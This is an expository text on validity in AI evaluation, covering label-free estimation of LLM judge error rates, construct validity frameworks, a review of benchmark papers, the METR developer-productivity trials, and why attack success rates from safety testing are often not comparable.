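Two judges can be enough to estimate error rates without correct labels if they mark two sets of answers. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) describes this method, which Hui and Walter introduced in 1980 for medical tests. There are six unknowns: each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of correct answers in each set. Each set provides three figures, so there are as many figures as unknowns.

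The sets must differ in their share of correct answers, or the second adds no new information. The judges' error rates must also be the same in both. A set of easy questions and a set of hard ones would violate this assumption if a judge is worse at marking hard questions. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) suggests using a statistical model to split a single dataset in two when no natural division exists. The judges' error rates must still be the same in both parts.

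#### Why shared errors break these methods

If three judges all pass the same wrong answers, a latent-class model will treat their agreement as evidence that the answers are right and overestimate the judges' accuracy. Allowing every pair of judges to share errors, separately for correct and incorrect answers, would add six unknowns to the model's seven, but the data from three judges provide only seven figures. Estimating the original seven unknowns uses all of those figures and leaves none to test the assumption that the judges err independently, so the model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong.

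Language models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that without assumptions about how the judges' errors depend on one another, the data can at best narrow the answer to a range.

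Ameur and colleagues simulated judges whose errors were increasingly dependent on one another. The average error of the three-judge estimate rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With human labels for a random 10% of the answers, the average error stayed at or below 1 point. They therefore recommend random human labelling as the default and the judge-only estimate as a secondary check, which seems right whenever trustworthy labels are affordable.

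All the methods in this section assume that every output has one true label. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When an item has several reasonable ratings, a judge's sensitivity and specificity on it have no clear meaning. Given many comments like the earlier one about pensioners, the Dawid–Skene model would probably classify the raters over 65 as inaccurate, because most of the others disagree with them.

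## Matching the reference to the claim

Even a perfectly corrected score measures only how often a model's outputs match the reference. To claim that the model "gives safe medical advice", an evaluator also needs grounds for thinking that matching outputs are safe. Psychologists and political scientists have debated for decades what justifies such an inference, and AI researchers have adapted several of their frameworks.

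### Four levels between an idea and a number

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier argued that others in their field paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the concepts they were meant to capture, according to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024). They proposed a four-level framework, which Wallach and colleagues adapted for generative AI. The table applies the framework to medical advice.

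| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept (everything people associate with a term) | "Safe medical advice", which might cover missed emergencies, wrong doses or needless alarm |
| Systematized concept (an explicit definition) | The share of replies about feverish babies that would lead a parent who followed them to delay urgent care |
| Measurement instrument (the procedure that produces scores) | Instructions for physicians and a rule for combining their judgements |
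| Measurement | 2% of replies |

Validity problems arise when one level doesn't match the next. For example, the definition in the table leaves out wrong doses, so a model could score a perfect 0% and still recommend a dangerous amount of paracetamol.

Comparing instruments can help locate the fault. When two instruments give different results, they may both be working properly if they use different definitions, but at least one is faulty if they use the same definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of mathematics benchmarks. MATH concerns "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath concerns AI's potential contributions to research, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

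The evaluator also has to decide which conversations the claim covers and how to sample them. A 2% rate of dangerous replies in conversations physicians invented may not hold for the questions parents actually ask.

### Does validity belong to the test or to the claim?

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores, not to the test itself. The same medical exam can therefore be good evidence that a model knows textbook medicine but poor evidence that it is safe with patients. Messick also brought together kinds of validity that psychologists had often treated separately. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) summarises this unified view, in which construct validity covers a test's content, its relation to outside criteria and the consequences of using it.

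The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure. The evaluator writes down every inference between the marks and the final decision, then looks for evidence for each one. A hospital that relies on a medical benchmark makes four inferences:

1. Scoring: the marks correctly record whether each reply met the standard.
2. Generalisation: the average would be similar with other questions, raters and runs.
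3. Extrapolation: a model that does well on the benchmark also does well with real patients.
4. Decision: given that performance, the hospital should offer the model to patients.

Correcting a judge's errors supports the scoring inference, and reliability studies support the generalisation inference. Neither supports the extrapolation or decision inferences, and the whole argument fails if any inference fails. More questions and narrower error bars therefore can't make up for a benchmark that has little to do with real patients.

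Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's causal definition of validity conflicts with Messick's view. Their definition requires a real attribute that causes the differences in scores, and whether a test meets that requirement doesn't depend on how much evidence anyone has collected or how people use the results.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* uses the causal definition to say what validity is and Messick's approach to establish it. It gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The scores are stable, but the highest-scoring models are the ones that trained on the site, so memorisation causes the differences in their scores. AI researchers can test such explanations more directly than psychologists can, because they can change a model's training and check whether the scores change as expected.

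The combination works well for abilities but less well for formative measures such as rubric totals, because the points in a total don't all have to come from a single property of the model.

A hospital may also need only a prediction. The psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that a test can be valid for a practical use if it predicts the relevant outcome, even when people disagree about what it measures. This is reasonable as long as conditions stay the same. But if developers start training models on exam-style questions, scores may rise without improvement in patient care. An evaluator who doesn't know why exam scores previously predicted good care will struggle to anticipate this.

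### Kinds of validity evidence

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) lists seven aspects of construct validity and treats validity as a matter of degree. The table shows what each aspect might involve for a model's score on a medical rubric.

| Aspect | What the evaluator would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether the scores look plausible to physicians and patients |
| Content | Whether the criteria cover the important ways advice can be unsafe, and nothing else |
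| Convergent | Whether the scores correlate with other well-tested measures of safe advice |
| Discriminant | Whether they correlate too strongly with separate properties, such as politeness |
| Predictive | Whether they predict something outside the rubric, such as how often nurses have to correct the advice |
| Hypothesis | Whether they fit what researchers already believe, for example that advice gets worse when patients leave out details |
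| Consequential | What happens when developers, hospitals and patients act on the scores |

These checks differ in strength. Implausible scores are a good reason to reject a measure, but plausible scores are only weak evidence that it is valid. Convergent evidence can mislead when both measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach's example is scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Several such scores treat arrests as a record of crimes, so they would probably agree even though some crimes never lead to an arrest and some arrests are mistaken.

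Their health-care example shows how an objective reference can be wrong for the claim. Some US health-care programmes give extra support to patients with complex needs, and use algorithms to identify who will benefit most. Many of these algorithms predict each patient's future costs and treat high costs as a sign of great need. Costs are an objective reference because they come from records and require no discretion to score. But a patient who has trouble getting care costs less than an equally ill patient who gets it easily, so costs can understate need.

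Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one of these algorithms and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach would have expected a higher share, given racial disparities in health in the United States. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health. Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in using costs to represent need.

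### Starting from the claim

Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and work towards a measurement. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also let evaluators start with an existing score and work towards the claims it can support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces their method to three questions for policymakers: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

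Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct. They apply this distinction to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond those questions.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | The questions cover the three subjects well, and accuracy holds up on other sets of questions |
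| The model will do well on PhD qualifying exams | The same, plus a correlation between GPQA scores and exam scores |
| The model will diagnose patients accurately | Proof that GPQA scores predict diagnostic accuracy, or a tested theory of how scientific and medical reasoning are related |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Good coverage of the different kinds of reasoning, strong correlations with other reasoning tests, and weaker ones with tests of memorised knowledge |

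In this framework, a benchmark that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. Judging each claim separately is more useful than declaring the whole benchmark invalid, but it also lets a developer choose whichever claim fits the scores. A hospital gains little from a well-supported claim about multiple-choice questions if it needs to know how a model performs in conversations with patients. It is therefore better to work backwards from the score when reading somebody else's results, and to start from the concept when designing a new evaluation.

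### What 445 benchmark papers reported

*Measuring what Matters* examined how often benchmark developers do this work. Andrew Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini excluded clearly off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring methods it used, and what its authors claimed.

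| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, and only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. People disagree about concepts such as harmlessness, so a contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, but it makes it more important for a paper to state which meaning it uses.

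The figure for construct validity is based on a loose standard of evidence, because it includes papers that only argued that their design was realistic. However, a benchmark can be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. The 16.0% is the clearest sign of a problem, because without an error bar or a statistical test, readers can't tell whether a small lead is more than chance.

The choice of tasks also limited what many of the scores could show. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many reused existing material. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

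These percentages are themselves based on ratings, usually by one reviewer per paper. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, the average chance-corrected agreement was only 0.524, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and practice may have changed since 2024.

### One claim and four references

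The claim "This model gives safe medical advice" is too vague to test. Suppose a hospital wants to put a chatbot on its website and narrows the claim to "When parents ask about a fever in a baby under three months, the replies don't lead them to delay urgent care." The hospital could test this narrower claim in four ways.

| Reference | What it supports | What it leaves out | What would help close the gap |
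|---|---|---|---|
| Exam key | The model picks the keyed answer to questions like these | Replies in its own words, and how dangerous each mistake is | Parents' real questions without answer options, and a separate count of dangerous errors |
| Physician rubric | Replies meet the criteria that physicians chose | Dangers that nobody wrote a criterion for, and what parents understand | Physicians who look for harm without using the rubric, and tests of what parents would do next |
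| Patient preference | Parents find the replies clear, kind or reassuring | Whether the advice is correct | A medical check of the replies parents prefer |
| Patient outcomes | Offering the chatbot makes delays or injuries more or less common than the alternative does | Why this happens, and whether it holds for other hospitals or later models | Records of what the chatbot wrote and what parents did, and repeat trials |

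Scoring answers against the exam key takes little work and can rule out a model that doesn't know the basic facts. But the person who writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant details, while a worried parent may not think to mention the baby's age. A percentage also counts all mistakes equally. Two models could each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, even if one model's 50 mistakes were all about biochemistry and the other's included 20 missed emergencies.

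A rubric can deal with realistic conversations, and the hospital can report failures on the most important criteria separately from the total. The main difficulty is that dangerous replies may be rare. If physicians check *n* randomly chosen replies and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 replies is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 100. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, physicians would need to check about 30,000 replies and find no dangerous ones.

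Patient preference could favour the dangerous reply. A tired parent may be relieved to read that the baby can wait until morning, and prefer that reply to one that sends them to hospital at midnight. Still, parents' reactions matter for safety, because they may ignore advice they find confusing or condescending. A better test would show parents a reply and ask what they would do in the next hour. Their answers are good evidence of how they understood the advice, and physicians can judge whether what they plan to do is safe.

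Patient outcomes are closest to what the hospital cares about. It could randomly assign families to the chatbot or to its existing telephone line, and compare how often treatment comes too late. Randomisation matters because parents who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who phone. But the trial would have to be very large. If treatment comes too late for one family in 1,000, the hospital would need about 23,500 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with the usual 5% significance test.

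The hospital also has to choose the outcome carefully. Counting hospital admissions could repeat the mistake of treating costs as need, since a parent who wrongly stays at home produces no admission. The hospital should also count unnecessary visits, because otherwise a chatbot that sends every family to the emergency department would look ideal.

Even a perfect trial would measure the effect of offering the chatbot, which isn't quite the same as the safety of its advice. Outcomes may be fine if most parents ignore bad advice, or poor if good advice is badly worded. The trial is the better reference for deciding whether to offer the chatbot, while physicians' review is better for a claim about the advice.

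### Developers' estimates of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), tested whether AI tools help developers finish work faster. The trial shows how far a subjective report can be from the quantity a claim is about.

Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours on average. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

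| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Comparison of recorded times | 19% more | 71 minutes |

Experts outside the study were also wrong. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

The recorded times were also self-reports, since developers logged how long they had spent on each task, though they typically recorded their screens as well. But for the log, they only had to say how long they had worked. To estimate the effect of AI, they also had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. For the logged times, random assignment provided that comparison.

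The 95% interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been very small. But the developers' estimate of a 20% reduction in time was far outside that interval. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down, and these numbers support that view.

An objective count wouldn't necessarily have been better than opinions. Earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before assigning them.

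#### Why the later results are harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals included zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

Some developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people. Because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helps most, METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than the estimates, but it considers the data very weak evidence about how much larger.

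Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while their AI agents ran. Time was a suitable reference in early 2025, but this change in how people worked had made it a worse one within a year.

In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects. Developers may well be much faster now than in early 2025, but their estimates are poor evidence of how much faster. Their reports and their reluctance to work without AI are much better evidence that they like working with it.

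### When attack success rates are comparable

Safety testers often try to make a model produce harmful outputs and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as successful. People use these rates to say that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often lack a sound basis.

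They compare them with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These observed rates estimate the rates in a wider population, which are what a doctor wants to compare. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients took part.

A comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing for the claim being made (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates are good estimates of those quantities (measurement validity).

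Coherence can fail because testers count success differently. Suppose two companies test the same model, which has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful output on each attempt, whatever the request. If one company makes a single attempt per request, it will report a success rate of about 5%. If the other makes 20 attempts per request and counts the request as a success when any attempt works, it will report about 64%, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the 64% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

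The mix of requests also matters. If one model is tested mainly on mild rule-breaking and another on requests for serious help with crime, a lower rate for one of them doesn't show which model is safer.

Measurement validity can fail even when two tests share a definition, for instance if the judge misses more harmful outputs from one model than from the other. A precise definition doesn't guarantee validity either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define harmful outputs as those containing the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

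A published rate should therefore come with the definition of success, the kinds of request, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and evidence about the judge's errors. Readers can then tell whether two rates estimate the same quantity. Confidence intervals don't provide this information, because they cover only sampling uncertainty.

### Is this too slow and expensive for AI?

The practical objection is that AI changes too fast for such careful validation. A trial with patients might take a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Experts' time is also expensive, and a company that delays a release to validate its benchmarks may lose customers to one that doesn't.

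Wallach and colleagues agree that getting AI researchers to adopt their framework will take a lot of work, but reply that any serious improvement would too. They add that evaluators who already think about their assumptions should find it fairly easy to write them down. Evaluators can use the framework without consulting social scientists, though Wallach and colleagues recommend consulting them when the stakes are high.

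Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) argue in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that rapid progress has made measurement design an afterthought, and that nobody should use an invalid measurement, however feasible it is. This rule is right for scores unrelated to the claim, but most scores are partly valid, and rejecting them all would leave decision-makers with even less information.

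Salaudeen and colleagues offer a more workable answer by matching the evidence required to the possible harm. A claim about medical triage needs strict tests and independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games needs much less evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies a similar principle to agreement between raters. It proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. These thresholds are easy to apply, but alpha measures only consistency, so raters who share a bias could pass all three.

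Some of the most useful steps take little time or money. An evaluator can take a minute to narrow a claim from "safe medical advice" to "correct answers to these exam questions". Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled set of items can have higher validity than a large one and cost less to run.

Other work stays useful after a model is replaced. A hospital can reuse its definition of a dangerous delay, its sample of parents' questions and its rubric to evaluate the next model. A trial that linked rubric scores to patient outcomes would be useful for even longer, provided the link held for new models. The hospital would need to recheck the link from time to time, because a new model might fail in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

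The objection is strongest for claims that only a long trial can support. A developer can release a model before such a trial is finished, perhaps with a nurse checking its replies, but can't yet honestly say that patients are as safe with it as with the existing service.
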